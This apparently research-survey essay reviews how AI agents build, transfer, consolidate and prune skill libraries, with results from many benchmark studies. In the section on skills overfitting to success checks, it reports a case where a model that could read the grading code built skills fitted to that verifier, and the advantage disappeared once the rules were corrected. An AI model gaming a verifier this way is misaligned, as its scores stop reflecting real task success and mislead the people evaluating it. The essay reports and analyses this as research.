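| RBioBench Clinical (programs for trial data) | Tasks | 1 of 6 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| RBioBench Omics (programs for biological data) | Tasks | 1 of 6 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| SciVisAgentBench (scientific images) | Families of data | 1 of 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

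Nearly all of the gain carried over on HealthBench, although its test questions came from specialties the agent had not practised. Only a third carried over on SpreadsheetBench, where the test tasks used the same types of operation as the training tasks. So the apparent difference between training and test tasks doesn't explain how much of the gain carried over, though Piao and colleagues point out that six benchmarks are too few to settle this.

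The five skills that kept all of their training gain in the test had gained no more than 7 points each. For the one on RBioBench Clinical, the gain was a single task in training and a single task in the test. Chance also accounts for some of the other skills' losses. With 40 training tasks, one lucky success adds 2.5 points, and counting only the skills that improved in training favours the lucky ones. Repeated runs would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

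Ten of the 36 test scores with learned skills were lower than the score with no skill. Eight of those ten skills had not improved the training score either, so a developer who compared training scores with and without the skill would have had a warning. The other two had improved the training score.

### How a fix for one task becomes a rule for all

On RBioBench, the agent writes programs that analyse data and save the results in files. SkillOpt's skill included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. In round 9, SkillOpt changed the instruction to require a summary file for every task. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

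An edit in round 2 of the same run had added general checks, such as confirming that all required files exist and that tables have the right number of rows and columns. It raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. The harmful edit had the larger training gain, so choosing between the two by training score would have favored it.

In other overfit skills, the method had also turned a fix for one training task into a general rule. One skill treated particular column names and an output file as if every task had them. Another applied a checklist to all tasks without specifying when it was relevant. DreamCoder guards against this because storing a pattern shortens the total code only if the pattern recurs. A method that edits a skill after each failure does not require a pattern to recur before storing it.

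A language model can judge the quality of a finished skill fairly well by reading it. Piao and colleagues had another language model score the finished skills without giving it any results. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills for the same benchmark, the skill with the higher score also did better on the test tasks. But the model was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. It predicted that both the round 2 and the round 9 edits would do harm. Across 45 edits, the correlation between its predictions and the actual change in test score was 0.39 for spreadsheets and about zero for RBioBench. A system that revises its own skills therefore has to test each edit on tasks before keeping it.

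A skill can also overfit to the way a benchmark marks success. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes code to control a simulated two-armed robot. One model attempts the tasks, and another revises a library of skills and notes after each round. In one version of the experiment, the second model learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, while in the other it could also read the code that judges success.

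In 16 of the tasks, that code didn't match the instruction. For example, the code for one task required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red one, but this requirement wasn't in the instruction. When Huang and colleagues tested the libraries on new arrangements of the objects in these 16 tasks, the agent succeeded 51.6% of the time with the library whose author had read the code, and 27.8% with the other.

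They then rewrote the success rules to match the instructions and rescored the same attempts. The scores became 45.0% and 47.2%, so the advantage disappeared. Testing on new arrangements had not exposed the problem because the original test used the same success rules as training.

### Keeping a guide instead of a skill

Piao and colleagues propose a different approach, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), which keeps only a guide on how to write skills. For each new task, the model reads the guide and the task's instructions and files, then writes a skill for that task alone. GSO discards the skill afterward, so a column name that matters in one spreadsheet can't become a rule for the next.

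The guide's six parts cover reading the task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, finding what went wrong and making a repair. When a training task fails, the model traces the failure to one part and rewrites only that part. GSO then tests the change on validation tasks, a separate set used to choose between versions, and keeps it only if it fixes more than twice as many of them as it breaks.

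GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks. Its lead over the best existing method ranged from 4.3 points on HealthBench to 22.5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it completed 47.5% of the tasks.

The comparison isn't equal, however. For every test task, GSO makes an extra model call to write the skill, checks its own output and can retry once, while the other methods do none of this. GSO also starts from a human-written guide. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained 12.5 points on the training tasks and 30 on the test tasks. On SciVisAgentBench, it lost 5 points on the training tasks and gained 11.7 on the test tasks. Learning from the training tasks would not normally improve test scores more than training scores.

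Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show which part of GSO causes the gain. Running the original guide unedited would show how much the learning contributed, and giving every method the same extra call and retry would make the comparison fairer.

*SkillGLoW* (2026) combines the two approaches. It merges skills from individual tasks into general procedures for families of tasks, then uses those procedures to generate a new skill for each task.

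### Was it the stored skill or the second attempt?

*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSkill-GUI, an agent that operates apps by looking at the screen and tapping or typing. The agent looks for a stored skill that fits the task and writes a new one if it finds none. If the attempt fails, the same model reviews the record of it in a separate session, and the agent edits the skill and tries again, up to two more times.

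Chen and colleagues built a library from 87 tasks on MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and tested it on 30 others. For comparison, they gave the model three separate attempts at each task without skills and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| | Tasks | Solved by EvoSkill-GUI | Solved in three plain attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a stored skill | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Found none and wrote a new one | 14 | 10 | 5 |
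| Total | 30 | 22 | 12 |

Chen and colleagues take the five extra successes in the first row as evidence of transfer, but the agent also had five extra successes on the tasks where it had no stored skill to use. In both groups, the agent could learn from a failed attempt before trying again, which the plain attempts didn't allow, and that alone might explain the gain. The two groups contain different tasks, so the stored skills may still have helped. Running the first 16 tasks again with an empty library would separate the two effects.

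EvoSkill-GUI's results on AndroidWorld, another set of phone tasks, raise the same doubt. The agent worked through 116 tasks and then 116 variants with different details. The plain agent failed 89 of the 232. Of those 89, EvoSkill-GUI solved 19 of the 65 where it reused a skill (29%) and 8 of the 24 where it wrote a new one (33%).

It therefore solved 27 tasks that the plain agent had failed, but its total was only 10 higher, so it must have failed 17 tasks that the plain agent had solved. Some of those failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs, but the skills could have caused others.

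In other tests too, frequent use of stored skills did not always improve results much. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports results from SkillFlow-Bench, which has 166 tasks in 20 families, with the agent starting each family with an empty library. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 62.7% to 71.1% when it could build and use skills. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.6 points despite a 67% skill-use rate, and GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6.0 points.

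### Harder combinations of known tasks

The clearest evidence for harder combinations comes from robots. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes programs to control a robot, studies what went wrong, and stores repairs that work. In one case, the robot couldn't reach a radio on a table because the program kept choosing a position too close to the table's edge. The stored skill is an instruction for later agents to try approaching from other directions when this happens. A repair like this applies to one step, so it can be useful in many longer tasks.

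Lu and colleagues built libraries from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short tasks with a simulated robot arm. They tested each library on ten longer tasks, such as putting two groceries in a basket. Each long task had two versions, one with the objects moved and one with the task altered. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one program per version, with no chance to debug it, and Lu and colleagues ran each program on 50 starting layouts.

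| Short tasks used to build the library | Success with objects moved | Success with task altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 90 | 22.6% | 38.3% | 30.5% |

This test changes only the library, unlike the EvoSkill-GUI test. The version with no library used the same model and also had a single attempt, so the difference of almost 26 points is good evidence that skills learned from short tasks can help with longer ones.

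Results varied widely between versions. With the full library, 10 of the 20 versions still had a success rate of zero, including every version that involved putting a bowl in a drawer or a mug in a microwave. Success on the altered task with soup and tomato sauce went from 78% with no library to 68%, then 2%, then 70% as the library grew. When the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90, eight versions got worse and seven got better, but the average rose because the improvements were larger.

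Some of this unevenness comes from the design of the test. A single program controls all 50 runs of a version, so one mistake in the program can ruin all of them. Each average therefore covers 1,000 runs but depends on only 20 programs. Lu and colleagues also suggest that some skills are misleading on new tasks, because ASPIRE checks a skill only when it enters the library.

*Skill2Real* (2026) also finds that skills learned on the same 90 short tasks improve results on longer ones, including with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Practicing on the long tasks themselves helps far more. ASPIRE succeeds on 97.9% of runs when it uses Claude Opus 5.5 and can debug its programs.

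Traffic simulation provides weaker evidence from outside robotics. In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that sets itself tasks in a widely used traffic simulator. In about 80 hours, its library grew from 5 skills and 10 pages of notes to 150 skills and 153 pages. They then tested three models on two held-out sets of 40 tasks, without letting the agent add to its library. The first set covers ten subject areas at four levels of difficulty, and the second is much harder.

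The largest improvement was 25 percentage points, or ten tasks out of 40, but the library didn't improve every model's results. The agent can also combine several skills. For one of the harder tasks, about planning infrastructure, it retrieved eight skills and two pages of notes, on subjects such as building a road network, public transport and cost-benefit analysis. None of them solved the whole task, so the agent assembled a new procedure from the parts. This single example doesn't show how often such combinations succeed.

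### New kinds of task

Huang and colleagues measured how the benefit of a library changes as the tasks become less familiar. These are the results for libraries whose author learned only whether each attempt had succeeded:

| Test tasks | Where the skills came from | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tasks with new arrangements of objects | The same task | 24.6% | 47.8% |
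| New tasks in the same benchmark | Ten other tasks | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO, another robot benchmark | The original benchmark | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| RoboCasa365, a benchmark of kitchen tasks | The original benchmark | 22.0% | 24.0% |
| RoboCasa365 | Other RoboCasa365 tasks | 22.0% | 33.0% |

The gain was 23 points on known tasks, 7.5 on new tasks in the same benchmark, and 5 and 2 on the other two benchmarks. The last two gains are three extra successes in 60 attempts and two in 100, which could easily be chance. The 23-point gain isn't strictly comparable with the others, because each known task had its own library, while the other tests used one library distilled from ten tasks.

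The last two rows are results on the same kitchen tasks, so task difficulty can't explain the difference between them. Skills from other kitchen tasks helped more than skills from another benchmark. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent left the transferred skills unused because the model's instructions for the new benchmark already included general advice about controlling a robot, and the skills didn't address what was difficult there. They base this explanation on what the libraries contained and how the agent behaved, and did not test it by removing individual skills.

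Other robot experiments are more encouraging. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), skills that an agent learned in one simulator raised average success in another from 40.3% to 49.1%. The largest gain, 24 percentage points, was on a two-armed lifting task, although the agent had practised with only one arm. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), agents learned eight new tasks on a real robot. Their programs succeeded 40.0% of the time with a library of basic skills from earlier tasks and 21.3% without it. Two of the tasks accounted for two thirds of the gain, and three didn't improve.

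*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested whether skills from one robot task help on another task for which the agent has no skill. These skills saved time for both agents tested, but improved first-attempt success for only one of them.

Outside robotics, *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) swapped skill libraries between two sets of questions that require combining several facts, one based on encyclopedia articles and the other on long conversations. Answers scored 1.3 and 1.8 points higher with the swapped libraries than with an empty one, on a 100-point scale of how closely an answer matches the correct one. These gains are small, and the two sets require the same kind of reasoning.

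In many studies, people also help with transfer by choosing the right skill, which an agent with a large library would have to find itself. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *SkillBuffBench* that almost all the evidence that skills help comes from settings like this. For example, Lu and colleagues tested an agent on a real two-armed robot and, for each of three tasks, gave it a matching skill from a simulation with a different robot. Success at lifting a can rose from 13 to 19 out of 20 attempts, and success with a drawer rose from 0 to 11.

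The evidence that skills transfer is therefore strongest for new instances of a known kind of task, where Piao and colleagues' results suggest that about half of a training gain may carry over. For harder combinations, the good evidence comes mainly from simulated robots, and for new kinds of task there is almost none. At most, these experiments moved from one robot benchmark to another or from one set of questions to another. None tested, for example, whether skills learned on spreadsheets help with medical questions. Piao and colleagues leave open whether even a general guide on how to write skills would help on a different kind of task.

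## Does consolidation beat keeping the raw experience?

An agent may improve with practice for reasons unrelated to its library. Suppose the club secretary's agent has no library but keeps its old programs and the secretary's comments on them. When the payment check comes up, it can reread the program that counted sign-ups and clean the addresses the same way, without having written a helper called `tidy`.

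*SkillRL* (2026) takes the opposite view, that experience transfers well only after abstraction. Yet its system condenses only failed attempts into lessons and keeps successful ones as demonstrations.

### Which comparison answers which question?

Comparing an agent with and without a library can't settle this, because the agent with the library has usually also seen its past attempts and done more computation. In a review of how researchers measure the effect of skills, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), the central point is that similar-looking comparisons answer different questions. These are the ones that matter here:

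| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| No memory, or the whole memory system | Is the system worth switching on? |
| Raw history, or raw history plus a library | Does the library add anything? |
| Raw history, or a library in its place | Should the library replace the history? |
| A small library, or a large one | How much should the agent be given? |
| A library, or a plain agent with the same budget | Is the library the best use of the computation? |

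A memory system changes both what the agent knows and how much computation it uses. For someone deciding whether to switch the system on, the extra computation is part of what they are evaluating. A claim that the system is efficient needs a comparison under a computation limit fixed in advance. A library can improve results when switched on yet show no advantage under that limit.

### Do skills add anything to raw history?

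*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Each domain has a series of 100 tasks, ordered from easy to hard, with chances to reuse earlier skills. After each task, the agent sees its score and feedback, and can write a new skill or revise an old one.

Guan and colleagues compared this agent with one that started every task afresh. Across three models and five domains, learning along the way raised the score in 14 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores cover only tasks on which both versions gave a valid answer. Over all tasks, the score rose in 13 of the 15.

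The gain could come from the skills or from the history and feedback that the agent also kept. To separate them, Guan and colleagues ran a version that kept the history and feedback but couldn't write skills. They did this for two models and three domains:

| Model and domain | No memory | Raw history | Raw history plus skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
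| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

On average, the skills added nothing. The individual differences are small and could be due to chance, since Guan and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. The result also doesn't show whether skills could replace the history, because the agent with skills also had the history.

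Skills seemed to help with some kinds of task. On questions with one exact answer, the agent with skills scored higher than the agent with raw history in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. Its leads were small, and the published rates imply a lead of three questions in one comparison and a single question in each of the other four. On tasks checked by a program, the agent with skills did at least as well in five of six comparisons. Raw history did better in five of six on open-ended answers, which a language model marked against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills make fixed procedures more reliable but can tie the agent too closely to old solutions when a task is open-ended.

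### Did the agent learn medicine?

On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 with no memory and 0.857 with raw history, consistent with 9 and 24 correct answers out of 28. Adding skills to the raw history left the score at 0.857, so the skills don't explain the gain. It is less clear what the agent learned from its history.

The model may mostly have learned how to present its answers. An exact-match test gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, such as a sentence where a single letter is required. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.750 on the same questions with no memory, although the two models were about equal on exact-answer law questions. It would be surprising if medical knowledge alone explained such a large gap. Feedback on one medical question seldom contains the answer to the next, but it can show what form an answer should take.

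The skills' contents support the same conclusion. One skill that Claude wrote for open-ended medical questions is mostly about where to save the answer, which fields to include, and creating the file before doing anything else. It also contains some medical content, mainly vaccination schedules.

Learning the right format is useful, but it isn't medical skill and may not help at a hospital that uses different forms. Regrading the original answers while ignoring format would show how many of the 15 extra correct answers had originally been wrong only in format.

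### Can lessons replace the logs?

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested giving agents a consolidated memory, made by one of several published methods, instead of the logs of past attempts. On the household chores of ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks with no memory, 90% with all the logs, and 85% with the best consolidated memory.

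They report seven such comparisons on ALFWorld and AppWorld. Using all the logs beat every consolidated memory in five of them. ACE, a method that maintains a growing list of strategies, won the other two, both on AppWorld, by 3 and 8 percentage points.

To find out what consolidation loses, they varied how GPT-5.4 could update its memory while it worked through a series of puzzles:

| Memory | Accuracy |
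|---|---|
| Model can rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| Model can only add entries | 50.0% |
| Model can only add entries, and can't see old ones while writing | 70.0% |
| Raw logs | 76.6% |

Some of the damage comes from rewriting, and some comes from old entries that mislead the model as it writes new ones. Even the best of these consolidated memories is worse than the logs, because the first summary already omits some information.

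Repeated consolidation can make an agent perform worse than it did with no memory. In another test, GPT-5.4 updated its memory from correct puzzle solutions, then tried the same puzzles again. Over ten runs with 33 puzzles, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% with no memory to 38.5% after ten passes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) also supports keeping raw experience. Simply keeping past work in the context beat purpose-built memory systems on most tasks across the benchmark's six domains.

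Consolidation can save effort even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026), agents made several attempts at the same task. Giving them short facts from earlier attempts, such as the location of a file, had no clear effect on accuracy, but it shortened the attempts by 19–26% on tasks where such facts stayed useful.

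### How much consolidated memory should an agent get?

The IBM system built by Jayaram and colleagues consolidates very lightly. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 short lessons from 147 practice runs, then merged only lessons with equivalent advice. This left 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson.

The full set raised DeepSeek's AppWorld score by 9.5 percentage points, and a selection of 47 raised it by 5.9. An earlier version of the system asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules, and the 12 it produced raised the score by only 2.9 points. Heavy compression therefore lost more than two thirds of the gain.

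A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer guidelines. It completed 39.9% of tasks with no memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and 55.4% with a selection of about 29. Jayaram and colleagues compared these settings on the test tasks themselves, so the best figure for each model is probably a little too high.

The agent rereads its guidelines at every step, so a larger set uses more tokens. The full set increased DeepSeek's token use by 78%, and the set of 47 guidelines increased it by 27%. Over the 168 test tasks, DeepSeek used about 1.2 million extra tokens per additional task completed with the full set, and about 670,000 with the smaller one. For gpt-oss-120b, the selected guidelines added only about 40,000 tokens per additional task completed.

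These results show that memory helped and that its size mattered, but they don't show that the agent needed consolidation, because no version received the raw logs. Zhang and colleagues compared raw logs with consolidated memory on AppWorld and found that raw logs did better with two models and consolidated memory did better with the other two.

### What if the plain agent gets the same budget?

Self-correction with extra computation explained LEGO-Prover's gains better than its library did, and the same may be true of web agents. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain agent with three methods that learn as they work, including Agent Workflow Memory. The agents with memory could take up to 10 steps per task. The plain agent kept nothing between tasks but could take up to 15 steps, and a simple program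 removed repeated text from the pages it read.

These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on 655 WebArena tasks, averaged over three runs. The first row shows the plain agent with 10 steps and unedited pages, averaged here from separate results for the four websites.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps | 41.4% | 72,700 |
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% | 73,600 |
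| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| Agent Skill Induction (skills as code) | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| ReasoningBank (written strategies) | 39.3% | 82,600 |

With this model, memory didn't help even at 10 steps, and five extra steps put the plain agent ahead. The 15-step plain agent also came first with two other models. The budgets match only roughly, and with GPT-5.4-mini the plain agent used slightly more tokens than two of the memory methods. On a second benchmark, of office software tasks, the plain agent tied with ReasoningBank for first place.

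In the original test of Agent Workflow Memory, a GPT-4 agent with workflows completed more than twice as many tasks as a similar agent without them. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the planning and navigation abilities that such methods once supplied.

On the shopping website, writing and retrieving workflows took about 6,300 tokens per task. The agent itself used about 16,000 more tokens than the plain 10-step agent, largely because the stored workflows made its input longer at every step.

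### Can a model get more out of its raw history?

*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of consolidation that keeps all the text and builds no library. The model reads 256 tokens at a time, then pauses to refine its key-value cache with extra passes over them. Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to work this way from the start.

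On unfamiliar code, a model with one extra pass predicted the next token as well as an ordinary model with 2.10 times as much context. A model with three extra passes matched an ordinary model with 2.39 times as much. So where the ordinary model needed 16,000 tokens, the models with extra passes needed about 7,600 and 6,700. They also learned more from examples than the ordinary model in several other tests.

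One extra pass roughly doubles the computation for training and the time to read a prompt, and three extra passes roughly quadruple them. Writing the answer takes only 2.6% longer with one extra pass and 7.6% longer with three. Lee and colleagues gave all the models the same amount of training text but not the same computation, so an ordinary model given the extra computation might do as well. They also didn't compare sleep with an external library. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn more from its history without shortening it.

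### When should consolidation win?

Rereading a long history soon costs more than building a library from it. Suppose an agent has logs of 50 sessions, each 10,000 tokens long. Rereading them takes 500,000 tokens per task. A model could instead read them once and write a library of 10,000 tokens. Over the next 200 tasks, the agent would read 100 million tokens of raw history, while building and reading the library would take about 2.5 million. Caching text that doesn't change would narrow the cost gap. The total is the same whether one agent does all 200 tasks or ten agents do 20 each, so a library starts saving money sooner when many agents share it.

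When an agent's history outgrows its context, the agent has to work from excerpts. Guan and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 in healthcare. Over all 100 tasks, it scored 0.658 with its full history, 0.631 with history and skills, and 0.574 with retrieved excerpts. Skills may therefore be more useful once the full history no longer fits. But the test covered only one model in one domain, and the agent with skills also had its history.

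Hajimiri and colleagues expect memory to do better when an agent works for longer on similar tasks, or when later tasks depend on information from many earlier ones. The tasks they tested were mostly self-contained, and their argument doesn't cover libraries that developers build in advance.

Zhang and colleagues, whose results favour raw logs, accept that logs won't suffice in the long term, because they grow without limit and are hard to combine into new solutions. They recommend keeping the logs as evidence and consolidating only selectively. Claude's dreaming partly follows this approach, because it leaves the old store intact. None of these experiments compares raw history with a library shared by many agents, although that is where consolidation should save the most.

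## What should a library keep, and what should it delete?

Consolidation needs a rule for what stays in the library. DreamCoder keeps a function if it shortens the solutions found so far. But a library is meant to help with later tasks, and the function that best compresses past solutions may be useless for those.

### Compressing the past or the future

Suppose the club secretary's agent is preparing a summer fair. Five of its programs contain the same eight operations for arranging stalls in a field. Another program uses four operations to pick a raffle winner. Counted in the same way as for `tidy`, a stall helper saves 8 × 5 − (8 + 5) = 27 operations and a raffle helper saves 4 × 1 − (4 + 1) = −1, so the agent stores only the stall helper.

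In the autumn, with the fair over, the club starts a monthly prize draw. Over the next year, the raffle pattern occurs 12 more times and the stall helper saves nothing. If the agent had stored the raffle helper in the spring, it would have saved 4 × 13 − (4 + 13) = 35 operations in all.

The agent's old programs contained no hint of this, but the committee's minutes might have. If *p* is the chance that the club will start a monthly draw, the raffle pattern has an expected 1 + 12*p* uses, and the expected saving is 36*p* − 1. The helper is worth storing if *p* is above 1/36, or about 3%.

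*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* calls these two approaches retrospective and prospective compression. Both score a helper by its size times the number of programs that contain it. Retrospective compression counts only programs the learner has already written, while prospective compression also counts the ones it expects to write. The paper proves that even with retrospective compression, finding the single best helper is NP-complete for very simple programs, which means no known method does it quickly in every case.

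### What people choose to save

To find out which approach people take, the study had 60 participants build two-colour patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. They started from a few basic shapes, which they could add, subtract, overlap, invert or reflect. They could also save any intermediate pattern as a helper and use it in all later trials.

Half the participants built 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one, so saving past solutions worked well. The other half built 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group combined the same hidden shape with a basic shape in four different ways. Starting from one finished pattern didn't let participants build the others in its group in fewer steps, so the hidden shape was the useful thing to save.

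Six computer models attempted the same sequences. One had no library, a DreamCoder-style model saved the pieces that best compressed all solutions so far, one saved only finished solutions, and one saved pieces at random. The other two used GPT-5.2 to write programs and helpers, one with the earlier tasks in its context and one without. Only the DreamCoder-style model and the two GPT-5.2 models completed both sequences.

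In the first experiment, people and the DreamCoder-style model both saved helpers that compressed the full sequence about as well as helpers chosen with hindsight. In the second, people's helpers still came close to those chosen with hindsight, but the helpers saved by the DreamCoder-style model and GPT-5.2 did worse. Prospective compression therefore best describes how people choose helpers.

However, it wins partly because none of the six models was designed to predict future tasks. The scores for people are also based on the helpers that participants saved most often as a group. This averages out individual mistakes, so one person's library could be much worse.

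### Failing to look, and choosing wrongly

The calculation that justifies storing a raffle helper for a 3% chance of a monthly draw would also justify storing almost everything, because it ignores the drawbacks of a larger library. In DreamCoder, every new function makes the other symbols slightly longer to encode. A language-model agent can fail to recognise that any of its skills apply, or recognise that it needs one and choose the wrong one.

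Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured wrong choices in January. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a list of 5 to 200 invented skills and a task that matched one of them, and had to answer with that skill's identifier. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the relation

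accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (*N*/κ)^γ)

where *N* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α was about 0.97, κ was 91.8 and γ was 1.72, which gives an accuracy of 90% with 20 skills, 72% with 50 and 20% with 200. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had a slightly lower κ of 83.5. Li describes the result as a phase transition, but the fitted curve falls steadily and has no cliff.

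Similarity between skills seems to matter more than their number. Both models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30% when the 20 skills formed ten similar pairs, such as one for adding numbers and one for averaging them. The largest library also contained many similar skills, because Li made its 200 skills by writing five variants for each of 40 categories. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among the five variants would score 20%, which is about what both models scored.

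With libraries of 60 to 120 skills, first choosing a group of similar skills and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models with real skills. As with SKILL.md files, the agent had to decide from the descriptions whether to open a skill. In one experiment, the library held 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, one of which was right for the task. Agents opened the right skill less often with ten skills than with one, and larger libraries made little further difference. Almost all of this drop came from runs in which the agent opened no skill. Agents opened a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs, and those were mostly skills with broad descriptions, such as a software architecture skill.

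These results are compatible. The most common mistake in Skill-Use was attempting the task without a skill, which Li's models couldn't do because they had to name one. Han and colleagues also filled their libraries with randomly chosen skills, which are seldom similar enough to confuse, and tested no more than 30 at a time. Li's models made few errors at that size too. Neither experiment shows how often an agent would choose wrongly among hundreds of real skills.

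When Han and colleagues put a skill's full text in the context from the start, agents recognised the skill more often, especially if its name was abstract, such as "tdd". Once an agent had recognised a skill, seeing the full text from the start made little difference to how well it followed the instructions. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) reports an extreme case with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent never opened a skill in 198 attempts when skills were listed on every turn, but it opened skills in 28 of 66 attempts when they were listed only while it worked on relevant files.

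Pushing agents to open more skills isn't a complete solution. In Skill-Use, the models that followed skills best also tended to open them more often on tasks that didn't need them. When an agent followed a skill poorly, it did worse than the same model with no skills, because it committed to a tool or format and then didn't carry the procedure through.

### Deleting what the agent doesn't use

Some maintenance seems to help. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports on AutoRefine, an agent tested on travel planning. Without regular pruning and merging, its library grew to 4.5 times the size and its pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

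*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for maintaining a skill library in agents that attempted the same machine-learning task up to 100 times. One rule deleted a skill if the agent had not selected it in five consecutive attempts. Another merged each new skill with an existing one if their embeddings were similar enough. The third put skills that had contributed to an improvement in every later prompt. Compared with keeping every skill, the rules raised scores by an average of 4.1%, 2.2% and 3.0%, respectively. All three helped with each of the three models on both benchmarks, although the differences between the rules are small.

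The deletion rule was severe. One model, GPT-6 Sol, selected only 0.5 to 0.6 skills per attempt, so five attempts could save at most about three skills from deletion on average. Its scores still rose, but each library served a single task, so a skill that went unused for five attempts had probably stopped being relevant.

The same rule could harm a library that serves many tasks. Suppose the secretary's agent has a skill for preparing the club's annual accounts, which one task in 50 requires. The chance that five tasks in a row don't require it is 0.98⁵, or 90%, so the agent would usually delete the skill before needing it again. With a limit of 50 tasks, it would still do so 36% of the time.

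DreamProver and *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a system for web agents, have the same bias. DreamProver deletes its least-used lemmas when the library is full, and *SCAFFOLD* removes skills unused for two rounds unless another skill calls them. Counting uses also gives a skill that saves a minute the same weight as one that saves a day.

Skill-Use suggests that deleting unused skills could also remove useful ones that are badly named. If an agent never opens a skill because its name is "tdd", the skill may only need a better name. Disuse alone doesn't show that a skill is worthless, so it would be safer to move unused skills to an archive that the agent searches only when nothing in its active library fits. Archived skills take up little storage, and the agent doesn't have to consider them when an active skill fits.

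Some systems guard against deleting skills too hastily. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that deletes a skill for causing errors only after a minimum number of uses, and tolerates more errors from skills that have been in the library longer. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also protects new skills. It warns against a strict limit on library size, because a full library would have to delete its lowest-ranked skill even if that skill ranked lowest only by chance.

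### Merging and rewriting

Merging keeps the content of similar skills in a shorter form, but skills with similar descriptions can do different things. Li's adding and averaging skills are easy to confuse, and an agent that merged them carelessly would lose one of the two operations. Giving them more distinct descriptions would be better.

Repeatedly rewriting a skill can also delete useful material from it, even if the skill itself stays in the library. *SKILL-KD* (2026) examines a spreadsheet skill that included a method for calculating bonuses across income bands, with a minimum and maximum for each. A later edit fixed a failure elsewhere but weakened the bonus calculation. When the model edited a skill without access to its edit history, the skill instead grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including rules about individual cells in particular spreadsheets.

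### Testing before keeping or deleting

A more direct approach is to test whether a skill helps. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that accepts a change to its library only if the change raises the agent's score on a set of selection tasks. This keeps out advice that sounds sensible but doesn't work. It also rejects useful skills that the selection tasks don't call for. If none of the tasks involves annual accounts, a skill for preparing them can't raise the score, so the test favours skills suited to past tasks, as retrospective compression does.

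Selm moves skills with low scores to a "graveyard" and doesn't let them return under the same name. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management* rejects any new skill that closely resembles one it removed as harmful. That could also keep out a corrected version of the old skill.

Giampieri's tool, Cortex, runs a coding agent several times with and without each proposed skill or note. It keeps the skill or note only if the agent used it, the results improved overall, and no task got noticeably worse. It applies a similar test before deleting anything. In a small repository built for the experiment, the resulting libraries raised the pass rate by 55 percentage points on new tasks that involved that repository's conventions.

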